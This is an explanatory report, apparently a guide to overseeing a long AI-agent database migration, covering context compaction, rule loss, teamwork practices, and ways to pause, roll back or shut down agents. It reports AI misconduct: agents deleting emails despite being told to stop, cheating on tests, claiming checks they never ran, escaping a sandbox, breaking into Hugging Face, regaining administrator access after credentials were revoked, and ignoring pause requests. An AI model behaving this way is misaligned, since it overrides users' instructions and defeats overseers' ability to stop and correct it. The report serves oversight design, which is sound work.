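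The loss depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. This difference may explain some of the increase over time, because the GPT models compacted often and so probably produced most of the later summaries.

Task scores did little to reveal these losses. Changing the compaction limit, and so the number of compactions, made no clear difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed. An agent can recover its progress from its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In the database move, the agent could therefore keep copying on schedule after losing a prohibition.

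Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them overall. It dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

Wang and colleagues found a much lower average of 17% in their tests. They mostly used smaller or openly available models and inserted rules into long conversations about other subjects, so the real coding sessions are probably a better guide to the database move.

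A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by harmless tasks and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in context, no model broke it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of sessions. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, the models never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary had kept it, but broke it in 40% of the other 63.

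Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen's tests were severe, because the summaries were very short and the final request was for exactly what the rule prohibited. When Chen allowed 300 words for the summary instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

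Missing rules don't explain all misconduct on long tasks. In the programming tests by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's email and other accounts. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to her account, which Willison quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It kept deleting emails while she messaged it to stop, until she reached the computer it ran on and shut it down.

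Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her account, but her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have agreed even if the instruction was missing during the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and may have missed something. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports the loss of the instruction as Yue's claim and doesn't confirm it independently. The text of OpenClaw's summary would show whether she was right.

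Wang and colleagues recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. It was then told to continue, in a message that didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in only two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. Losing the instruction can therefore cause this kind of accident, although the experiment can't establish what happened to Yue's inbox.

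Yue said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. A two-hour rehearsal of the database move could mislead the company in the same way if the agent's context never fills up. The company could lower the compaction limit so that the agent compacts its context a dozen times during the rehearsal, and then check which rules remain in it.

### Notes, task lists and separate reviewers

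A harness can also clear the context completely and start a fresh session from notes. The new session has only the standing instructions and whatever the previous one saved. Anthropic published a design for this in November 2025. As AI Engineer (2026) summarises it in the page for a conference talk, one agent first turns the user's request into a set of files:

- a list of the features to build, with a flag for each that records whether it passes its tests
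- a progress file
- a Git repository, which keeps a history of every saved version of the code
- a script that sets up the working environment.

Later sessions work on one feature at a time and leave the files up to date for the next session. For the database move, the list could contain one entry per table. The supervisor can read the same files as the agent, which makes a restart easier to check than a summary hidden in the model's context. But if the agent sets the flags itself, each flag is only another progress report from the agent, so an outside check, such as the sample comparison, should set the flag for each table.

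In March 2026, Anthropic explained that it had preferred restarts to compaction because its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, even after compaction. Starting a fresh session solved the problem but took extra time and computation, and it worked only if the previous session's notes contained enough to continue the work.

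The same post describes a newer harness with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator tests the result as a user would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing before each stage of work on what "done" meant, with 27 criteria for one stage.

Anthropic separated the last two roles because agents tend to praise their own work. But in early runs, the evaluator often identified a real fault, then reasoned that it didn't matter and approved the work. An engineer had to compare the judgments in its logs with his own and revise its instructions several times.

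Anthropic tested the harness by asking for a program that lets people make video games. A single agent produced one whose game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a working game, but at more than 20 times the cost. This is a single comparison by the company that designed the harness, and it doesn't show which part made the difference. It also measured software quality, not whether the agents followed any prohibitions.

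Notes can also mislead the next session. Some agents have a memory system, which stores facts from earlier work and periodically merges them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. For example, "the engineer allowed deletions in the practice database" might become "the engineer allowed deletions". Dropping the limits led to unauthorised actions, and labelling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated them.

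When facts changed, agents that never removed old entries from memory did worse than agents with no memory. Agents stayed accurate if the system withdrew entries that newer facts contradicted. A note that the agent may skip the address test until noon should therefore disappear at noon.

### Delegation and a change of model

An agent can delegate part of its work to a sub-agent, which is another agent with its own context. The main agent writes a description of the job, the sub-agent works from it, and the main agent usually receives only a final report. This keeps the main context short. Salle and colleagues suggest delegation as an alternative to compaction but have not yet tested it.

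Information can be lost when the main agent delegates a task and when the sub-agent reports back. If the main agent writes "load the remaining tables" and omits a prohibition, the sub-agent never receives it. If the sub-agent finishes with doubts about 300 records but reports "all tables loaded", the main agent has no reason to check them. A supervisor can find these omissions only if the harness records each sub-agent's full trajectory, because the main agent's trajectory alone would show a reasonable request and a satisfactory answer. Anthropic's engineers also worried that a planner's mistakes would spread to the agents that followed its plan, so they told the planner to leave out detailed technical instructions.

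A company might also replace the model partway through a run, perhaps because of an outage or to save money. The new model inherits the files, the permissions and the old model's summary. Chen tested what happens when one model acts on another's summary, using only rules specific to an organisation. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions with its own summary and 13% with GLM's. Each combination had only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. A company that switches to a more careful model should give it the original instructions again rather than rely on the inherited summary.

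The quality of an agent's work can also depend on which model writes the summaries. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write them, Opus 4.6 reproduced research papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain the difference.

The harness may not suit the new model either. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date. The company had added restarts to its harness because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early. Opus 4.5 rarely did, so its engineers could remove them. Switching from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 mid-run could then bring the problem back. The log should therefore record which model produced each step, and supervisors should know when the model changes.

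### Three ways to keep one rule

Suppose the finance team itself is loading the billing table in the new database. At hour 11, the evening supervisor types, "Never write to the billing table." At hour 19 (03:00 on Tuesday), the harness compacts the context. The summary lists the tables still to copy but omits the rule, and the handoff note at hour 24 doesn't mention it either.

At hour 27, the agent finds that 3,000 billing records are missing and copies them from the old database. Missing records are one of the five vital signs, so the display improves. The finance team loads the same records the next day, and the table then contains each of them twice. The company may charge 3,000 customers twice after it switches the website over.

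We can roughly estimate the risk from the earlier results. If a summary drops 36.8% of rules about what to leave alone, and an agent breaks 40% of the rules it has lost, the chance of both after one compaction is

0.368 × 0.40 ≈ 15%

The two figures come from different experiments, and Chen's sessions always included a request to break the rule, which many real runs would lack. But a 60-hour run gives the harness many more chances to drop the rule.

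The company could protect the rule in three ways.

| Method | What happens at hour 19 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it in the prompt | The rule returns only when someone types it again | The night supervisor may not know it |
| Store it outside the agent's memory | The harness adds the exact wording to the new context | The agent can still break it |
| Enforce it through permissions | The database continues to refuse writes to the table | It covers only what a permission can express |

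Repeating a rule reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule immediately after compaction in their email experiment, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. Some summaries had already turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete emails, so the restated rule conflicted with the rest of the context. Stating a rule more forcefully or more often before compaction also made it more likely to survive, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 turns.

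Storing the rule outside the agent's memory works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a separate list and add the list to the context after compaction. The list captured over 90% of the rules. In tests with two possible answers, models chose the one that followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without the list. In Chen's main tests, restoring the exact wording after every compaction reduced violations to zero. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Rules that the company knows at the start can go in the system prompt, where compaction didn't increase violations.

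A file that the harness reloads can serve the same purpose. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. But an agent that can edit the file can also change the rule, so the supervisors should control the file for the database move.

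Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that Claude Code's safety classifier enforces a limit stated in conversation only until compaction removes the message. The agent and the classifier can therefore lose the same rule at the same time. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic recommends permission rules, which don't depend on what the model reads. An "ask" rule requires a person's approval, and a "deny" rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic states elsewhere that deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts.

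Writes to the billing table are best blocked in the database. A harness rule that looks for certain commands might miss a write inside a program the agent has created. If an engineer removes the agent account's write access to that table, the database will reject the write however the agent attempts it. An engineer could enforce the first of the agent's two original prohibitions similarly, by limiting the account's writes in the old database to a separate table for its progress markers.

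The company should still keep the rule's wording in the agent's context. Otherwise, the agent would see only an unexplained error and might look for a way around it, as OpenAI's paused model did with its restrictions. Many rules also can't be enforced through permissions. For example, a database setting can't make the agent consult an engineer when a customer's records look unusual, so that instruction has to stay on the protected list.

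Each entry on the list should include who set the rule and when it ends. If the finance team finishes on Wednesday morning and wants the agent to correct billing records, a supervisor can then remove the entry and have an engineer restore write access. If the entry stayed on the list, the agent would have write access but still be instructed not to use it.

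## Teamwork practices and which of them apply to an agent

A permission can stop the agent from writing to the billing table, but it can't ensure that the agent mentions 3,000 missing billing records or that the supervisor explains that the finance team will load them tomorrow. Flight crews and surgical teams train people to volunteer such information and to check that their colleagues have understood it. Some of these habits also work with an AI agent, while others depend on human qualities that an agent may lack.

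### What joint work requires

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people who coordinate their actions. They must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

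Klein and colleagues call the agreement a Basic Compact. It usually goes unspoken, and people have to keep renewing it. Each person puts the team's goals ahead of their own short-term ones, corrects misunderstandings when they notice them, and tells the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving. An agent that can't finish its task within its instructions would have to report this and wait. OpenAI's paused model instead got out of its sandbox and published its results on GitHub.

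Common ground can break down without anyone noticing. During an army exercise that the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure. With an agent, the harness can confirm that a message has entered the context, but not that the message will affect what the agent does.

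Skilled teams learn to predict one another by working together for a long time. Klein and colleagues note that organisations with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. In the database move, both the supervisors and the contents of the agent's context change often, so the procedures need to be written down.

In 2004, the researchers thought no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They expected that future agents might take part as a young child or novice does, with a literal understanding of language and little ability to anticipate. Current models understand loosely worded requests far better than that. It is less clear that they can keep to an agreement for 60 hours.

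### Observability, predictability and directability

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) added predictability and developed a method for designing robots around all three. Each requirement applies to both the person and the machine.

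| Requirement | Definition | What the agent would have to do | What the supervisor would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Make relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible, and notice other people's signals | Show what it is copying, what it will do next and what it is unsure about, and take new messages into account | Tell it about outside events, such as the finance team's work |
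| Predictability | Act consistently enough for others to plan around | Follow the agreed order of work and announce changes before making them | Give instructions that are consistent with those of earlier shifts |
| Directability | Be able to influence others and be open to their influence | Change course when told to, and ask for help or give warnings | Answer its questions and act on its warnings |

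Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency between team members. A hard dependency must be met before the work can proceed, such as the agent's need for a password. A soft dependency is an opportunity to help, such as by warning a colleague or admitting to running late. In their experience, good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies. An agent that copies every record but never mentions that the disk is filling unusually fast handles only hard dependencies.

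The agent in the database move meets each requirement only partly. Its overseers can see what it does but may not be able to see why. Klein and colleagues describe a similar problem on highly automated airliners, where pilots sometimes wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Overseers can answer the first question from the vital signs and the log, but for the other two they rely largely on the agent's own text.

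Flexibility makes an agent useful, but Klein and colleagues point out that making an agent more adaptable can also make it less predictable. They suggest policies that limit what an agent may do and that people can change while it runs. The permissions on the billing table are such a policy, and they make one part of the agent's behaviour predictable without requiring anyone to predict the rest.

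The company shouldn't try to maximise any of the three. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and recommend just enough to support the ways team members depend on each other. A supervisor who receives a message about each of the 20,000 steps can observe everything the agent does but has no time to understand it.

### Crew resource management

Airlines developed crew resource management (CRM) to reduce accidents caused by poor teamwork. It covers communication, decision-making, leadership and situation awareness. Hospitals teach a version often called crisis resource management. According to *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, trainees usually learn the desired behaviour in a lecture or small group, practise it in a realistic simulation, then review their performance, often on video.

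*Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes* notes that many hospitals adopted CRM because it seemed plausible. Later evidence is encouraging. Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *Saving Lives*, combined earlier studies of team training in health care. Fierce Healthcare's *Team training for healthcare staff can reduce patient death, medical errors* reports that the analysis covered 129 studies with 23,018 participants, and that training could reduce patient deaths by 15% and medical errors by 19%.

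Other reviews are more cautious. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* cites an analysis by O'Dea and colleagues, who found that CRM-style training substantially improved knowledge and behaviour in the short term but had less effect on attitudes. They called for more research on its long-term and clinical effects. Evidence about particular habits can be weak. In one study of a children's cardiac intensive care unit, staff became more likely to raise concerns with the leader of a resuscitation team. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* rates the study's quality of evidence as C, the second-lowest of four grades.

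Crew resource management programmes teach several habits together, so their overall results don't show how much each one contributes. The training also works by changing people's attitudes. A company that rents its agent's model can copy the procedures, but it usually can't train the agent to value them.

**Briefing.** Before a flight, the crew discusses the plan, who will do what, and how they will respond if something goes wrong. The supervisor can do the same with the agent by asking, for example, what it will do if the old database runs short of disk space. If it answers that it will delete tables that look unused, the supervisor has found a dangerous plan before the run begins. A safe answer is less informative, because the agent may no longer retain it by the second night. The supervisor should turn important answers into permissions or written conditions for escalation.

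**Callouts.** Crew members announce important readings and actions aloud so that colleagues can check them against their own expectations. An agent's callout is most useful if it contains a prediction that someone can check. For example, at hour 24 the agent might announce that it will copy about 200,000 records in the next hour. If the independent count rises by only 50,000, the supervisor knows something has changed. One callout an hour would produce eight per shift, which is few enough for the supervisor to read.

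In **readback**, a pilot repeats an instruction from air traffic control, and the controller confirms or corrects it. Medical teams call this closed-loop communication, and it resembles the last step of I-PASS. Readback catches instructions that the listener misheard or missed. People usually remember what they have just repeated long enough to act on it, and they know that colleagues will hold them to it.

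An agent's readback shows that the agent received the instruction, but not that it will follow it later. Suppose the agent had replied at hour 11, "Understood, I will never write to the billing table." The reply would have been accurate, but compaction at hour 19 could still have removed both the rule and the reply. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule before compaction helped it survive, so a readback may help by putting the rule into the conversation a second time. But an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK institute's security exercises.

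Klein and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging a signal and reporting back how one understood it. A language model can repeat a sentence without applying it correctly, so the supervisor should ask about a specific case, such as what the agent will do if billing records are missing. The correct answer is that it will report the missing records and leave the table alone. If it answers "Copy them from the old database", the supervisor would discover the misunderstanding 16 hours before it does any harm. Even a correct answer doesn't replace the database permission.

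It is harder to check that an agent follows the purpose of an instruction than that it follows the wording. Baum and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that responds correctly to every immediate reason to slow down, merge or yield, but ignores its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. An agent could similarly read back and follow every rule about individual tables while putting speed ahead of keeping customers' records correct.

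In **cross-checking**, one pilot enters a setting and the other verifies it. The supervisor can likewise check the agent's work against evidence from outside the agent. The agent can also check the supervisor. If an engineer has approved changes to one practice table and the supervisor types the name of another, the agent can compare the command with the approval in seconds and ask which is correct. This is a good use of an agent because a mistaken question does little harm. The agent may miss the difference, though, so its check should only supplement others.

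**Speaking up.** CRM teaches junior staff to challenge a senior colleague who is making a mistake. *Interventions to facilitate interprofessional collaboration in the operating theatre* calls this skill "assertiveness with respect". A junior doctor may stay silent out of fear for their career. An agent has no career to protect, but a model can learn to side with its user, so the company should test whether its agent objects to a harmful instruction. It should also let the agent send an objection to someone other than the supervisor who gave the instruction.

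The supervisor may need this training more than the agent does. By hour 40, the agent has examined far more of the database than anyone on duty, and it explains its decisions fluently, so the supervisor may defer to it as a junior pilot defers to a captain.

### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most used agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work.

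Some developers anticipated failures and limited the agent in advance. One kept a list of things it must never delete. Others accepted the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

The developers also planned with the agent. They asked it to draft a design, questioned its choices, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Some wrote the most important part of the code themselves as a guide. One had learned not to leave the agent alone with a large task, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. In the database move, the agent might use one date format in the customer table and another in the orders table unless a shared plan set the format for both.

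Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, which would be of little use in a job expected to take 60 hours. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. That is reasonable ten minutes into a job, but after two days it would mean losing a lot of work.

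Reviewing the finished work was the most common topic in the interviews. The developers found it hard to understand large amounts of code they hadn't written, and each correction by the agent meant another review. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used:

- **Trusting the plan.** They assumed that if the plan was good, the agent had followed it and the work was good too.
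- **Trusting passing tests.** They checked the test results instead of the code. One argued that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests.
- **Skimming.** They glanced at summaries, explanations and parts of the code for anything that looked wrong.
- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas.** One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and "they looked legit".

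One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answers more when they agreed. This is a form of cross-checking, but two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can examine everything an agent produces. But a single mistake can make several shortcuts fail together. In the database move, if the plan contains the wrong date format and the agent writes its tests from the plan, the program will match the plan and pass the tests despite the error.

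The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to work without live monitoring. The interviews show how experienced people work, but they don't measure how many errors each method catches.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent that stops to ask a question gives the supervisor a chance to correct it before it acts. Anthropic found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In a blog post about the study, the software company Cosmic gives the rates as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

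Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of its stops.

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops are little evidence of an agent's judgement. An agent that lacks a password, for example, can't continue without asking for one. Requests for approval are more relevant to preventing harm, but they made up only about one in nine stops.

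These questions matter more if people are less involved in difficult work. In separate data from customers who build their own agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

Anthropic treats the increase in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The rate of questions alone can't show whether an agent asks about the right decisions. Suppose that 20 decisions in the database move need a person. Two agents could each ask 30 questions, with one covering all 20 decisions and the other covering only five and making the remaining 15 alone.

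The company could measure how well an agent judges when to ask a question by giving it practice tasks, half of which lack important information. If the agent asks in 80% of the incomplete tasks and 10% of the complete ones, OpenAI's monitorability formula gives it a score of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The practice tasks should include long runs, because Anthropic's data come from interactive sessions in which someone was usually available to answer, and OpenAI's paused model often kept trying instead of asking.

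An agent can also ask a sensible question too late. Klein and colleagues describe automation that corrects for ice on an aircraft's wing without telling the crew. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and then have to take over unprepared. Similarly, the agent in the database move might respond to a shortage of disk space by deleting its own temporary files all evening. When none remain, at 2 a.m., it asks for permission to delete the 12 tables, which leaves the supervisor little time to find an alternative.

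Klein and colleagues warn that alarms set at a fixed threshold, the usual remedy, tend to go off too early or too late. The company could instead require the agent to report when it starts using a workaround and how long it expects the workaround to last. The supervisor could then add storage in the evening.

### The dispute over calling an AI a teammate

To improve coordination, Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave more like "interdependent teammates" and less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines. If designers only divide a job between a person and a machine, they may overlook ways each could help the other. Treating the machine as a teammate encourages designers to plan for warnings, questions and changes of direction.

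The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "team" obscures responsibility. If an agent deletes live customer records, a person chose its permissions and a person decided whether to approve the deletion. Calling the agent and its supervisor a "team" may suggest that they share the blame.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company can design for two-way communication without calling the agent a teammate, and can use the word while still naming a responsible person. But calling the agent a teammate may lead supervisors to expect it to behave like a human colleague. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues note in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* that much of the research on automation as a team player bases its idea of a good team player on human teams. Klein and colleagues warn that people can often infer how a human teammate thinks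 from their own thinking, but usually can't do this with machines.

Members of human teams usually have shared stakes. A pilot is on the same aircraft as the passengers, and a surgeon's reputation suffers if a patient is harmed. Employers can also use pay and promotion to bring an employee's interests closer to their own. Baum and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't carry over to AI agents, because the problem is learned dispositions rather than a rival interest that incentives can redirect. An agent's dispositions may differ from what its user wants, and the company running the database move can't correct them with a bonus or a warning.

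Teams also depend on candour, because a Basic Compact works only if people admit when they are in trouble. Models sometimes claim to have completed checks they never ran, and the rate varies widely between models, so a company should measure an agent's candour before relying on it. Human colleagues also hide mistakes, but a manager usually has years of experience with people and some knowledge of the individual. An agent's supervisors may lack that knowledge, because a new version of the model can behave differently from the one they knew last month.

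Shneiderman's objection is strongest on accountability. A colleague who deletes the wrong database table can explain the decision to an inquiry, apologise to customers and lose their job. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't bear the consequences. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

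The handoff note should make clear who made each decision, so that the next supervisor knows whom to ask about it. A supervisor should write "I allowed the agent to skip the address test until 12:00" rather than "The agent and I decided to skip the address test", which makes the decision sound shared.

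## Pausing, reversing and stopping an agent in time

Naming a responsible supervisor prevents harm only if that person can step in before the damage becomes serious. An intervention comes in time if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to serious harm

The clock starts at the agent's error, not at the first alarm.

### The time budget for an intervention

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a supervisor checks its work every 30 minutes. An error can occur at any point between two checks, so the next check comes 15 minutes later on average. By then the agent has taken 300 more unreviewed actions, or 600 in the worst case. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching the error, the average delay rises to 45 minutes and 900 actions. The supervisor may then need 15 minutes to understand what happened, and the agent will take another 300 actions in that time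 if it keeps working.

At the slower pace of the database move, the first figure falls from 300 to about 80. But one step can matter more than all the others, and the time available to intervene depends on the error.

| Error | Time to serious harm | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping day and month from hour 6 | 54 hours, until staff switch the website over | Any check that leaves time to convert the records again |
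| Letting the old database fill up | About 18 hours from the hour-24 reading to the 15% limit | A check every half-hour, or even every shift |
| Deleting a live table | Seconds | A block beforehand, or a good backup |
| Uploading customer data to an outside service | Seconds | Only a block beforehand |

Faster monitoring helps little with the errors in the last two rows. For slower errors, the supervisor can gain time by pausing the agent before investigating, because the time to understand then no longer counts against the budget. This works only if the pause also stops whatever is causing the damage.

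### Interventions from a question to a shutdown

Asking the agent a question is the mildest intervention. It takes a minute and interrupts nothing, so the agent's programs may continue to do damage while the supervisor waits for an answer. The harness can reduce this risk by letting the agent reply but blocking its tools until the supervisor has read the reply.

A supervisor worried about one kind of action can remove the permission for it and let other work continue. The supervisor must first know what else depends on that permission. For example, if an engineer removes all of the agent's write access to the old database, the copying software can no longer save its progress markers there and may fail.

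A restriction can also lose its effect without anyone switching it off. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) imagine a delivery service run by several agents. At first, vehicles need a fresh route for every trip, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. The agents then learn to save old routes and repair broken links between themselves. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but vehicles keep entering the closed region, even though every agent acts within its role. Requiring a current authorisation for each trip at the point of dispatch would keep the region closed.

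Han and Boyle count an intervention J as feasible only if it meets two conditions:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect, including after the agents adapt, and service is the useful work that continues. The organisation chooses a ceiling ε for risk and a floor u for service. Shutting everything down satisfies any ceiling but fails any floor above zero. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea, but the delivery example shows why a company should check both that the button works and that the restriction still prevents the harm.

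During a pause, the harness stops sending requests to the model, but someone has to stop the agent's running programs separately. The pause has to come from the harness because an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's did when it kept deleting her emails. Agents may also ignore such messages from each other. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, one agent complained that others had "ignored our pause requests", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

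Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier saved state. In the database move, this is fairly safe for the new database. If supervisors at hour 24 restore the version from hour 22, they lose two hours of copying, which the agent can repeat. Restoring the old database to the same point, however, would erase two hours of customer orders. If the agent has deleted a live table from the old database, an engineer should instead restore the backup to a separate machine, copy back only the missing table, and add the changes made since the backup.

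A rollback also needs to restore the agent's notes to the same point. If they still record batch 41 as loaded after the rollback has removed it, the agent will continue with batch 42 and leave a gap.

A rollback cannot recall information that has left the company. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a team can restore its code while a message the agent sent remains public. They therefore want checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, since a request for approval after a payment comes too late. Of the 63 research papers and other public documents about agents that they examined, monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in six and recovery in two. They chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and developers may have recovery methods they don't describe, so the counts don't show how many agents lack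 recovery methods. Before a long run starts, a company should still ask its supplier how recovery works.

Revoking credentials disables the passwords and keys an agent uses to reach other systems. It leaves the agent running, and it works only if the company knows about every credential the agent has. It can also disrupt other systems that share the credentials. For example, if the website and the agent use the same database account, revoking it takes the website offline.

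Revoking agents' credentials can be an incomplete measure, as OpenAI's response in July shows. On 5 July, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for an internal software service that they had taken over. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different weakness. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on another model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again.

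A full shutdown ends the agent's process, and supervisors should save its logs and context first if they can do so without delay. They also have to find and stop every copy of the agent. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations responsible for the break-in, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work using that family of models. It later found one more version with little traffic, which it shut down on 29 July. A complete shutdown does not undo what the agent has already done, and OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

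### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without further action while people decide what to do. For a train, this is usually a standstill. A nuclear reactor's fuel still needs cooling after shutdown, as the Three Mile Island accident showed, so shutting down isn't enough to reach a safe state. An aircraft has no safe state until it lands.

There may be no safe moment to stop an AI agent, because stopping the model doesn't stop the events it has already started. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payments to a new bank account and has notified half the customers. If it stops there, some payments will go to each account, and nobody may be ready to reconcile them. An agent may also be preventing a problem that could return when it stops. For example, if it clears temporary files every hour, the disk could fill without it.

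For most of its 60 hours, the database move has a safe state in which the agent is idle, its copying software has stopped between batches, and the website keeps using the old database, which holds every record. New orders go to the old database, and the new one can catch up later. An abrupt stop can also be made safe if the software loads each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. Without transactions, a stop halfway through a batch could leave customers in the new database without their orders, and a restart might load some records twice.

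This safe state disappears when staff switch the website over. If they stop when half of the web servers use the new database and half the old, new orders are split between the two and neither database is complete. Staff then have to finish the switch or quickly return every server to the old database. A few hours later, going back would lose the orders that exist only in the new one. The company should decide before the switch who can reverse it, how, and until what time.

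### How long discovery took in 2026

The table compares five incidents from 2026. Dates are in US time except for the Australian agency's response.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software service | 26 June | 27 June, by OpenAI's security monitoring; full extent found on 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; on 20 July, by OpenAI | Hugging Face revoked credentials and rebuilt machines; OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 19–20 July |
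| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August, in OpenAI's review of old runs | OpenAI emailed the agency, which read the message on 11 September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| An internal Meta agent exposes user and company data | March | Two hours later | Not described |

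The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Meta row is based on a single sentence by Srikumar and Nguyen, who don't say who caught the exposure.

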